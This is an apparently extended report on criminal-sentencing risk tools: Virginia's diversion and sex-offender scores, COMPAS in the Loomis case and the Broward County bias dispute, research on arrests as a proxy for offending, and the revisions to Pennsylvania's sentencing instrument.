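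Meanwhile, the reconviction rate among offenders recommended for diversion had risen. In the 2001 study that led to the statewide tool, 12.4 per cent of those it would have recommended were reconvicted. When the commission later checked the forms courts had filled in, the rate among those recommended was 19.1 per cent for drug offenders and 21.8 per cent for larceny and fraud offenders. Over the same period, the rate for the whole sample had fallen from 31.7 to 27.1 per cent.

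The new tools did better in the commission's study, especially for drug offenders. The comparison favours them somewhat, because it compares scores calculated by researchers with forms completed in the field, and because the commission tested the new tools on the same people whose data it had used to build them. The tools were only slightly less accurate in repeated tests on random subsamples. But among offenders who now receive the same recommendation, about 12 per cent of drug offenders are reconvicted, compared with 19 per cent of thieves and fraudsters.

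The worksheet ranks offenders by risk, which has little to do with blame. On the 2013 version for larceny and fraud, a 20-year-old woman convicted of larceny gets 22 points for her age and 13 for her sex and offence. Her total of 35 is over the limit of 31 even if she has no record. A 45-year-old man convicted of larceny who has two earlier felony convictions and has been locked up nine times gets 1 point for age, 9 for sex and offence, 5 for the convictions and 4 for the times he was locked up. His total is 19, so he is recommended for diversion from prison. Few cases like hers reach the worksheet, because the guidelines often recommend probation for a first offence. The commission did give up some accuracy by excluding race, which predicted reconviction, because it regarded race as a proxy for social and economic disadvantage.

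### What judges did with the recommendation

The recommendation is a ticked box on the cover sheet of the guidelines, and judges may ignore it. Ostrom and colleagues examined 5,158 drug, fraud and larceny cases from the pilot circuits, of which 2,043 were eligible for the tool.

| Score | Diverted | Not diverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 270 | 215 | 485 |
| 10 or more | 404 | 1,154 | 1,558 |
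| All | 674 | 1,369 | 2,043 |

The cut-off worked as designed, since 24 per cent of these people scored nine or less. Judges diverted 33 per cent of the whole group, more than the goal required. But most of the people they diverted scored above the cut-off, and 44 per cent of low scorers went to prison or jail as the guidelines had originally recommended. Judges gave no reason in nearly two-thirds of the cases where they rejected a recommendation to divert.

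Judges and probation officers were uneasy about how the score treated unmarried, unemployed men under 20. Such a man began with nine points, so anything else on his record put him over the limit. The judges and officers accepted that these men often reoffended but thought they were the offenders who most needed services. The commission replied that its tool measures risk and does not assess need.

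Ostrom and colleagues then followed 555 of the diverted people for an average of about two years. People with higher scores were more likely to be rearrested. Of the individual factors, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest, but age, employment and marriage did not. The commission pointed out that Ostrom's team had counted any arrest, while its own studies counted felony convictions. Ostrom's team had also studied only people whom judges chose to divert. If judges picked the young men who seemed most promising, this would have hidden some of the effect of age.

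The evaluation put the net benefit of diversion in the pilot at $1.2 million, though the commission's 2012 report gives $1.5 million. The state had a net gain of $3.1 million because it paid for fewer prison places. Local governments lost $1.7 million because they ran many of the jails and programmes that took the diverted people.

In the pilot, judges diverted 56 per cent of the people recommended for an alternative, compared with 42 per cent in fiscal year 2012. The commission's *2025 Annual Report* counts 4,225 people assessed in the year to June 2025. The tools recommended 49 per cent of them for an alternative, and judges diverted 49.3 per cent of the people recommended. About a third of the alternatives included jail in place of prison, down from about half in 2012.

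Surveys suggest why so many recommendations fail to change the sentence. In a 2018 survey of Virginia judges by John Monahan of the University of Virginia and colleagues, cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results. Another 38 per cent said they relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Related research suggests that judges are more likely to divert low-risk people where the county offers an alternative, such as mental health treatment.

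### Whether the tool reduced imprisonment

None of these figures measures how many people avoided custody because of the tool, since judges would have diverted some of them anyway. The commission found that diversion of eligible offenders rose by nearly 30 per cent in the pilot circuits between fiscal years 1996 and 2001, compared with 4 per cent in other circuits. But the pilot circuits had started from a lower rate, so some of the increase may have been catching up.

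In the first of two analyses of the statewide tool, Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. The two groups were alike in age, record and recommended sentence, so a difference in their punishment was probably due to the recommendation to divert. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

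To estimate the tool's overall effect, they compared sentences before and after July 2002 for people eligible for the tool, using ineligible people to account for other changes over time. They excluded the pilot circuits. Neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence changed detectably. The chance of a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by about one percentage point, but they do not treat this as a firm result.

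The two findings are consistent if judges became harsher towards people who did not get the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found this pattern after estimating what scores defendants would have had before the tool existed. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had wanted the tool only to reduce punishment, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

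If judges had simply moved prison places from safer people to more dangerous ones, reoffending should have fallen. One reason it did not may be that the tool adds little to what judges know. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac put the AUC of the statewide tool at 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A much more complex model with more data reached only 0.591, so they do not blame the tool's design. The people assessed are hard to rank because they have similar offences and no violent record.

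Judges also had other aims. Under the 2002 tool, being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, more than the nine for five or more past incarcerations, but judges tend to see youth as a reason for leniency. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. Even so, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants' after Virginia began using the tool.

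Race is not a factor in the score, but among defendants with the same recommended prison term, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than black defendants to be classed as low risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that racial gaps in sentencing widened statewide. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', a result that was borderline statistically significant.

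### A tool for raising sentences

Virginia has used a separate risk tool for sex offenders since July 2001, and it can only make the recommended sentence harsher. The commission built it from a study of 579 people convicted of sex felonies. The study counted people as reoffenders if they were rearrested within five years for a sex offence or another crime against a person. So Virginia requires a conviction to count someone as a reoffender when the score might reduce a sentence, but an arrest is enough when it might increase one. One reason may be that such a small sample would have had too few reconvictions to model.

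A score of 28 or more means the guidelines always recommend prison. The top of the recommended range also rises, by 50 per cent from 28 points, 100 per cent from 34 and 300 per cent from 44. A range that would normally end at five years ends at seven and a half, ten or twenty years instead. A judge can therefore impose a longer term and still follow the guidelines, but the bottom and midpoint of the range do not change.

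Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it. But after the tool came in, the average sentence for rape fell by roughly 24 per cent, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Their preferred explanation is that a low score protects judges from public anger if they are lenient and the person reoffends. Several judges had suggested this to them, though the study does not test it directly. Judges now seldom sentence in the extended range. In fiscal year 2025 they did so in 11 per cent of sexual assault cases at each of the two lower risk levels, and in none of the 61 rape cases where it was available.

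### Does a quota hold the goal in place?

A supporter of Virginia's approach could reply that a quota is still the clearest way to hold an allocation goal fixed, because officials can count a 25 per cent share but can't measure "due regard" for safety. A quota also stays the same size when the recorded outcome is flawed. If police and courts began to catch twice as many reoffenders, a cut-off set at a fixed probability would exclude many more people from diversion, while a quota would still divert the same number.

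This is an advantage, but Virginia's quota applied to recommendations, and the legislature wanted fewer people in prison. The share of offenders recommended for an alternative and the share who received one diverged almost immediately. By 2025 about half of those assessed were recommended for an alternative, and about half of those recommended received one, or 24 per cent of everyone assessed. That is close to the original goal of a quarter, but only by coincidence, because no rule connects the rate of recommendations to the rate at which judges follow them. The 24 per cent also includes people who went to jail and people whom judges would have kept out of prison without the tool.

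The official compliance measure would not reveal a failure either, because a judge who ignores the recommendation and imposes the usual prison term still counts as agreeing with the guidelines. Most of the 88 per cent agreement rate for assessed offenders in 2025 comes from ordinary sentences of this kind.

A firmer quota would count the people kept out of custody, compare that number with an estimate of how many would have avoided custody anyway, and report jail separately. Separating jail makes a large difference. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of judges always following the statewide tool, the chance of incarceration would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if everyone recommended for an alternative had stayed out of custody, but by only 7 points if those facing prison had gone to jail for a year instead.

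A legislature that wanted to guarantee the number of people diverted would also have to bind judges, who now have the last word. In the final version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In their earlier simulation, strict adherence raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The legislature would have to decide whether to accept these effects on young people.

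## COMPAS in Wisconsin and Florida: a corrections tool used at sentencing and checked against rearrest

Virginia's sentencing commission built its risk tool for judges, under a law that set out its purpose, but judges in Wisconsin began using a tool that a private company had built for corrections staff. The company, Northpointe (now equivant), called it COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as the statewide tool in 2012. By 2015 a state appeals court had approved a judge's use of it for a different purpose, sentencing.

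Staff complete COMPAS from the person's criminal file and an interview. One part of the report assesses needs in areas such as employment, housing and substance abuse. Another part gives three risk scores, each from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other three charges but let the judge consider them.

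The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. It also warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor nonetheless told the judge that Loomis's high risk and "high needs" were factors in choosing a sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences came to six years of confinement and five of supervision, out of a maximum of 17 and a half years.

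Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that judges did not know which state's population the company had compared Loomis with. The judge answered that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. If that is right, the case is poor evidence of how much a score changes a sentence, but better evidence of how easily a judge can cite a score as one of the reasons for a sentence, even when the document containing the score warns against it.

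### What the court allowed

Loomis argued that the use of his risk scores violated due process. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check the scores' accuracy. He also said the scores violated his right to an individualized sentence, and objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. In July 2016 the state supreme court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider COMPAS within limits.

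According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, a judge may use risk scores to identify people bound for prison who could be diverted, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of probation and supervision. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that a risk tool is "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence, as Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports.

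The court also required officials to attach warnings to the scores, including that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately classifies black offenders as higher risk. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the ruling cited the organisation's own investigation of COMPAS.

Permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart in practice. A judge may ask whether an offender would be safe to supervise in the community, and if the answer is no, the usual alternative is prison. Loomis's judge reasoned this way, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted it because other factors supported the conclusion and the scores had not been decisive. Almost any judge who gives several reasons can pass that test. Virginia's experience suggests a further difficulty, since Stevenson and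 Doleac found that a tool meant only to reduce punishment there seemed to make judges harsher towards people it did not recommend for diversion.

The company's description of its product widened too. Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which the court had cited, described COMPAS as support for a corrections department. Later, equivant announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions".

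### Off-label use

The legal scholar Erin Collins calls this use of risk tools at sentencing "off-label," borrowing the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose regulators have not approved. She points out in *Punishing Risk* that the tools' creators warn that they did not design them for decisions about imprisonment or its length. She concedes in Richmond Law Magazine's *Numbers game* that off-label use is not necessarily bad medicine. Supporters ask why officials who can predict recidivism should not use that knowledge widely. Collins answers that using the information at sentencing distorts the decision and may send more people to prison.

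The prosecutor's remark about Loomis's "high needs" shows one way this could happen. A probation officer following the risk-need-responsivity model treats addiction or unemployment as a reason to offer help. If a prosecutor lists needs among the reasons for a sentence, the same interview answers can support a harsher one. Someone who committed an identical crime but had a home and steady work would face fewer arguments for a harsh sentence. The Wisconsin court did not settle whether this is proper, because Loomis challenged only the risk scores, not the use of the needs assessment.

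Judges weigh future risk with or without a score. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats predicting recidivism as part of a sentencing judge's job, along with choosing a punishment that fits the offence. According to *Assessing Risk*, the Model Penal Code revision directs state sentencing commissions to develop their own actuarial instruments.

This is a good defence of considering risk, and of tools like Virginia's that a commission builds for sentencing, but a weaker one of borrowing a corrections tool. Loomis's pre-sentence report explained that the scores concern new crimes after release from custody. A judge choosing between probation and six years' confinement would want to know Loomis's risk under each sentence, which a single score cannot provide. *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016) lists four main problems, two of which are relevant here: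 confusing risk with blame, and failing to separate assessing risk from reducing it. The prosecutor's list of factors mixed risk, blame and risk reduction.

### What both sides in Florida counted as reoffending

Broward County, Florida, also used COMPAS, and in May 2016 ProPublica published a test of the scores there. Among people with no new arrest within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did have a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe's researchers replied that a high score was about equally likely to be followed by an arrest for both races, and that the AUC was also about the same. Several later papers proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's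 when the groups have different rearrest rates. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 60 per cent of those flagged as high-risk in each group have a new arrest. In the first group, 50 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 50, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people with no new arrest, or 40 per cent. In the second group, 30 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 20, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 70 people with no new arrest, or 11 per cent.

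Northpointe and ProPublica both measured reoffending by arrests. Northpointe's guide defined recidivism as a new misdemeanour or felony "offense" within two years, and ProPublica followed that guide in counting new arrests over the same period. ProPublica also made a processing error, which the economist Matias Barenstein identified in 2019. It applied the two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to those with one, which would make rearrest look more common than it was. Correcting the error makes the count more accurate, but it still measures arrests rather than crime. The local validation that Wisconsin lacked would have the same limitation if it compared scores with Wisconsin arrests.

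*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* finds that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of rearrest. Whether the claim about reoffending is true depends on who offends without being caught, and the Broward data do not contain that information.

### How few hidden offenders it would take

Fogliato and colleagues asked in 2020 how much undetected reoffending would overturn the conclusions in the Broward dispute. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that police arrested every black defendant who reoffended but missed some white defendants who did. The number of undetected white reoffenders in their results therefore represents the extra share that police miss among white defendants compared with black defendants.

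They first examined calibration, which Northpointe's defenders had emphasized. If 7 in every 100 white defendants had offended without being arrested, COMPAS could fail a standard test of equal calibration no matter how those defendants were distributed across the scores. If 4 in 100 had, it could fail under some distributions. White defendants would then be more likely to offend than black defendants with the same score, so the tool would be biased against black defendants even though it was calibrated for arrests.

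A different test, which compares the two races at each of the ten scores, found no significant difference in the original data. But 20 hidden white offenders were enough to produce one if they all had a score of eight, where the races already differed most. It seems unlikely that hidden offenders would all have the same score. When Fogliato and colleagues limited the number hidden at each score to about a tenth of the white people with a recorded rearrest at that score, it took 30 hidden offenders to produce a significant difference.

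Fogliato and colleagues also tested a common response to ProPublica's finding. Some critics had suggested that the racial gap in errors was a by-product of different rearrest rates and would disappear if the rates were equal. The researchers assumed that white and black defendants actually offended at the same rate, which required 12 in every 100 white defendants to be hidden offenders. For most ways of distributing those people across the scores, the gaps in error rates grew. COMPAS had already given low scores to 48 per cent of white defendants with a new arrest, so if many hidden offenders also had low scores, the tool had missed an even larger share of white offenders.

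Hidden offenders also make the overall accuracy uncertain. Measured against arrests, the AUC was about 0.69 for both races. If 12 in 100 white defendants were hidden offenders, their true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.84.

The same reasoning can show that an apparent bias may not be real. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its tool seemed to overestimate risk for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and found the same pattern. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a new arrest. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, and their risk scores were distributed in the right way, the tool could have been equally calibrated for both races. Police would then have failed to arrest 6.9 per cent of the white offenders who reoffended.

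These are mostly best and worst cases. They show that a small error in the records could reverse a conclusion about fairness, but not whether the error exists or which race it favours. Finding that out requires evidence about how often different people's offences lead to arrest.

### Drug arrests and violent arrests

The evidence of unequal detection is fairly strong for drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, while black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that black people make up an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of those arrested for drug offences. On those figures, the number of arrests per user is nearly three times as high among black people as among everyone else.

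Researchers had long regarded arrests for violent crime as more trustworthy than other arrests. Victims' descriptions of offenders in national surveys give roughly the same racial mix as these arrests do, and police have less discretion when someone reports a violent crime. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that violent arrests could measure involvement in crime with almost no racial bias. Several researchers testing risk tools for racial bias therefore checked them against violent arrests alone.

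*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examined that assumption in 2021, using police records of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white. The share of incidents that led to an arrest was as follows.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
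|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested for robberies and assaults known to the police, the opposite of the gap for drug offenses.

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 per cent, and black people made up 57 per cent of offenders. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, so the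 statewide gap was 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

The study offers two possible explanations for low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how departments record crime could also contribute. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race, their estimate varied with the victim's race, the offender's age and the area, so they concluded that a single estimate would be misleading.

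The records also have serious flaws. They leave out unreported crimes, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. They may include wrongful arrests, and they mostly count Hispanic people as white. The results may not hold outside the 16 states.

Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that switching to violent arrests would solve the problem. A tool trained on data from both Memphis and Nashville would tend to underestimate offending by the kinds of people more common in Memphis. The type of violence matters too. Suppose two men each have a 0.30 chance of committing a violent crime that the police learn about, but one would commit rape and the other aggravated assault. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 29 per cent of rapes and 63 per cent of aggravated assaults. The first man's chance of rearrest is therefore about 0.09 and the second's about 0.19.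 A court using those figures might treat the first man more leniently even though he is just as likely to commit a violent crime.

COMPAS's general recidivism scale predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, so it combines offences for which arrests may be biased in opposite directions. Drug arrests probably exaggerate black people's offending relative to white people's, as Fogliato and colleagues assumed in their 2020 calculation. Assault arrests may understate it, at least when data from several cities are pooled. Even if violent arrests within a city are reasonably even-handed, drug arrests there may not be. The overall bias depends on the mix of offences, which would change if police stopped making arrests for marijuana, although the scale would still be labelled a measure of recidivism.

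### Choosing inputs without seeing offences

Developers who cannot correct the outcome measure can still choose what information the tool uses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their advice about leaving out neighbourhood on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They built one model that predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

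The researchers had no record of who had really reoffended, so they simulated it. They set each person's chance of offending at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where

z = −1 − (age ÷ 100) + (past arrests ÷ 2) + ρ × (1 if the area is heavily policed, otherwise 0)

The number ρ represents the assumed link between being arrested in a heavily policed area and offending, among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 per cent chance of offending if the arrest was outside a heavily policed area. If the arrest was in a heavily policed area, the chance is 31 per cent when ρ is −0.5 and 55 per cent when ρ is 0.5.

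The simpler model was better at identifying the simulated offenders when ρ was negative, but the model with neighbourhood did better once ρ was high enough. Since nobody can observe ρ, the simulation cannot show whether a real tool should include neighbourhood. To decide, the developer has to make an assumption about how policing and crime are related.

The 2021 findings on violent crime make that position harder to defend. The case for leaving out neighbourhood assumes that heavier policing leads to more arrests per offence, which is plausible for drugs. For simple assault, however, police agencies with larger shares of black offenders tended to have more officers per resident but lower arrest rates. A developer who dropped neighbourhood to correct for drug policing could therefore make the estimates for assault less accurate.

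### Does the score predict rearrest or youth?

Age raises a related problem because it strongly predicts rearrest, but many judges treat it as a reason for leniency. Earlier researchers found that models using little more than age and prior offences predict about as well as complex ones. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposed a test of whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not. She applied it to the Broward scores, comparing how well they predicted rearrest within two years with how well they predicted being under 25 and being black.

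For each comparison, Coston rescaled the scores to fit each outcome as well as possible, measured the prediction error for every person, and tested whether the errors were smaller for rearrest. The test assumes that the score predicts youth or race at least as well as rearrest unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

COMPAS did not pass either comparison. For age, the p-value was close to 1, so there was no evidence that the score predicted rearrest better. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold Coston used to account for running two tests. She calls results like these inconclusive because the score may be flawed or the test may have missed a real difference.

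The age result is probably weaker than it looks, because a forecaster with no useful information has a smaller average error on rarer outcomes. If 20 per cent of people are under 25, giving everyone a 20 per cent chance of being under 25 produces an average squared error of 0.16. For an outcome that 45 per cent of people have, giving everyone a 45 per cent chance produces an error of about 0.25. Fewer people in the Broward data were under 25 than had a new arrest, so predictions of age had this advantage, and rescaling the scores does not remove it. The comparison with race is fairer because about half the people in the data were black.

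AUC is more informative here because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being black. So the score separates younger from older defendants almost as well as it separates people with a new arrest from people without one. Some overlap is inevitable if young people really do offend more. But a judge who takes "high risk" as a fact about a defendant's character may be responding largely to the defendant's age, and may then punish a young defendant more harshly for being young, when youth would otherwise have counted in mitigation. Coston adds that the data cover only people who had the chance to reoffend, so they provide little information about defendants who stayed in custody.

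### The cost of fairness when accuracy means rearrest

Researchers can adjust a model so that it labels similar shares of black and white defendants high risk. The adjusted model usually predicts rearrest less accurately, and critics say this harms public safety. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that much of this harm is an illusion, because people who get rearrested and people who are dangerous are different groups.

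In the article, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai trained models on the Broward data and found that an ordinary model widened the racial gap in the data. A model adjusted for equal rates lost about 31 per cent of its accuracy for black defendants and 4.5 per cent for everyone else. They then compared predictions with arrests in the following two years. The article's labels for the two kinds of error seem to switch partway through, but its discussion of the results supports the following reading.

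| Error, measured against rearrest | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly labelled high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Other defendants wrongly labelled high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants wrongly labelled low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants wrongly labelled low risk | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model avoided 87 false alarms and missed 190 more people who were rearrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the 190 figure overstates the harm, since racial bias affects who gets arrested. They suggest that the adjustment could correct the error in the arrest data and leave the model no less accurate at predicting recidivism.

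Whether it could depends on what the 190 people had done. If the adjustment only moved people from high risk to low risk, the adjusted model would match the ordinary one in accuracy about offending only if at least 52 of the 190 had not offended at all, and more if any of the 87 had offended undetected. Heavier policing alone would not produce that result. It would explain why police caught these people and not others, but those caught would still have committed crimes. The argument about reoffending in general therefore requires that more than a quarter of the 190 were arrested for crimes they did not commit, and the article does not measure how many were.

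The argument is much stronger if the predictions are meant to prevent violence, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they ultimately are. An arrest for drug possession is then a poor reason to call someone high risk, and at least 52 of the 190 could easily have had new arrests only for nonviolent offences. On that view, the ordinary model was less accurate than it seemed from the start, for defendants of every race.

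Their evidence that arrests for violent crime are also racially biased is less convincing. They point out that black people make up a smaller share of convictions for violent crime than of arrests, but witnesses' reluctance to testify could produce the same pattern. The claim also fits poorly with the finding that police were less likely to arrest black offenders for robbery and assault. Equal rates of high-risk labels would correct for bias in the arrest records only if the adjustment matched the size and direction of that bias, which both vary between drug offences and violence.

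A developer who wants to predict violence could train the tool on violent arrests alone, even though such arrests are rare. The developer could also require a conviction, as Pennsylvania's sentencing commission eventually did.

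## Pennsylvania: five proposals, two definitions of recidivism and a narrower use

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission spent nearly ten years on its risk tool and published five proposals before courts began to use it. The legislature ordered the tool in Act 95 of 2010. Under Pennsylvania Statutes' *§ 2154.7 — Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2026), the tool is meant to help judges "determine the appropriate sentence within the limits established by law". Judges may use it to evaluate the relative risk that someone will "reoffend and be a threat to public safety", to decide whether a case needs a fuller assessment, and to choose candidates for alternatives such as boot camp or drug treatment.

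Legislators also wanted to curb a growing prison population by finding other punishments for offenders who did not threaten public safety, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) lists fairer sentencing as another aim.

These purposes require different predictions. An official trying to save prison places wants to know who is likely to return to prison for any reason, including breaking a parole rule, while one trying to protect the public wants to know who is likely to commit a crime, and probably a dangerous one. In April 2018 the commission's definition of recidivism covered new arrests and returns to prison for technical violations. By July 2019 it covered only new crimes that ended in conviction.

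### The proposals

The commission published its first version in April 2015 and started again when advocates objected. It studied the effect of removing age, sex and county from the scale. It kept age and sex but left out county, which many commentators regarded as a proxy for race.

The second version appeared in April 2017, in the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument*. The commission had calculated its recidivism rates from arrests, but was already reworking the data to leave out arrests that a minor court had dismissed. Minor courts hold preliminary hearings and can dismiss a complaint before trial. So the commission had doubts about counting every arrest a year before it published the April 2018 definition.

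The table compares the later versions. It draws on two Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing documents titled *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018 and 2019) and, for the version in force, on *Section 305.1* of the Pennsylvania Code. The November 2018 column relies on the commission's 2019 description of that version.

| | April 2018 | November 2018 | July 2019 | In force since July 2020 |
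|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome, within three years | Rearrest, or recommitment to state prison for a technical violation | Probably rearrest leading to conviction | Rearrest leading to conviction | Rearrest leading to conviction |
| Scales | Ten: nine for general recidivism, one for crimes against a person | Two: general recidivism and crimes against a person | One, for general recidivism | One, for general recidivism |
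| Cut-offs | One standard deviation below and above the average for similarly serious offences | Low below 5, high from 10 | Low below 5, high from 12 | Low below 5, high from 12 |
| Share labelled high risk | About 16% | About 16% | About 4% | About 4% |
| What the judge sees | A summary with the risk category and the tool's accuracy | A summary with the risk category, factors and recidivism rates | "RNR Report Recommended" | "Additional Information Recommended" |
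| Stated use | Decide when to order a fuller report, not raise or lower the sentence | Help the judge choose a sentence | Identify cases for a fuller report | Identify cases for more information, not increase punishment |

A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If they follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, which leaves about 16 per cent at each end.

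The commission built every version since April 2018 from data on the same 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. The factors have not changed either: age, sex, the number and types of earlier convictions, the type of the current offence, whether there is more than one current conviction, and any juvenile record. Comparing only the lists of factors would not reveal that the tool had begun to predict a different event.

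### From rearrest to conviction

Under the April 2018 definition, a person counted as a recidivist if they were arrested in Pennsylvania for a new felony or misdemeanour within three years of release or, for people sentenced to supervision in the community, within three years of the sentence. A person also counted if the state returned them to prison for a technical violation within three years of release. In effect, only people who had already been in prison could count in this second way. If a parolee and a probationer each missed an appointment, the parolee might count as a recidivist and the probationer would not, because the judge had given them different sentences.

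The July 2019 definition counts an arrest only if it led to a conviction, and it excludes technical violations. The commission published this definition with a list of changes made since November 2018, which did not mention a change in the definition. The switch therefore probably came between April and November 2018.

The commission describes using convictions in place of arrests as one of several steps to reduce the tool's racial impact. *What You Need to Know About Pennsylvania's Criminal Sentencing Algorithm*, by the law firm Pittsburgh Criminal Attorney, credits the Defender Association of Philadelphia with winning a switch from arrest to conviction records in 2017. If that is right, the change must have been to how the tool counts a person's past record, because in April 2018 the tool still predicted rearrest.

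The new definition lowered the base rate. In the data the commission published in 2019, 33.7 per cent of offenders counted as recidivists. In the Pennsylvania data that Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed, 43 per cent of white offenders alone had a new arrest. The two samples may differ, but the gap roughly indicates how many people stop counting as recidivists when the definition requires a conviction.

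It is harder to say whether the switch reduced racial bias, because requiring a conviction does not correct unequal chances of arrest. If police are more likely to catch one group's offences, the bias remains unless prosecutors and courts happen to offset it.

The commission reports that the tool is about equally accurate across races, and that any difference favours black offenders because the tool underestimates their risk. But the commission measured this against convictions. If conviction records exaggerate black people's offending, as they probably do for drugs, a score that is too low for predicting convictions could be right, or even too high, for predicting offending. For robbery and assault, the records could instead understate black people's offending. The commission's finding about reconviction therefore does not settle which group the tool favours.

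These rules also define "conviction" unusually broadly, to include acceptance into some diversion programmes, which let defendants avoid an ordinary trial or sentence. In July 2019 the definition named Accelerated Rehabilitative Disposition, a programme mainly for first offenders. By November 2024 it no longer did, though it still named two other diversion programmes. If courts and officials read this as an exclusion, it affects the tool by reducing both the number of people with a prior conviction and the number who count as recidivists. The development sample and the cut-offs stayed the same.

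### Why the rate of crimes against a person fell

In April 2018 the commission reported that 11 per cent of offenders later had a recorded crime against a person, a category that included simple assault. In 2019 it gave the rate as slightly less than 5 per cent. Both figures are for people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, so a change in behaviour cannot explain the difference.

The removal of technical violations cannot explain it either, because they had counted only towards general recidivism. The outcome for crimes against a person had always required a new arrest.

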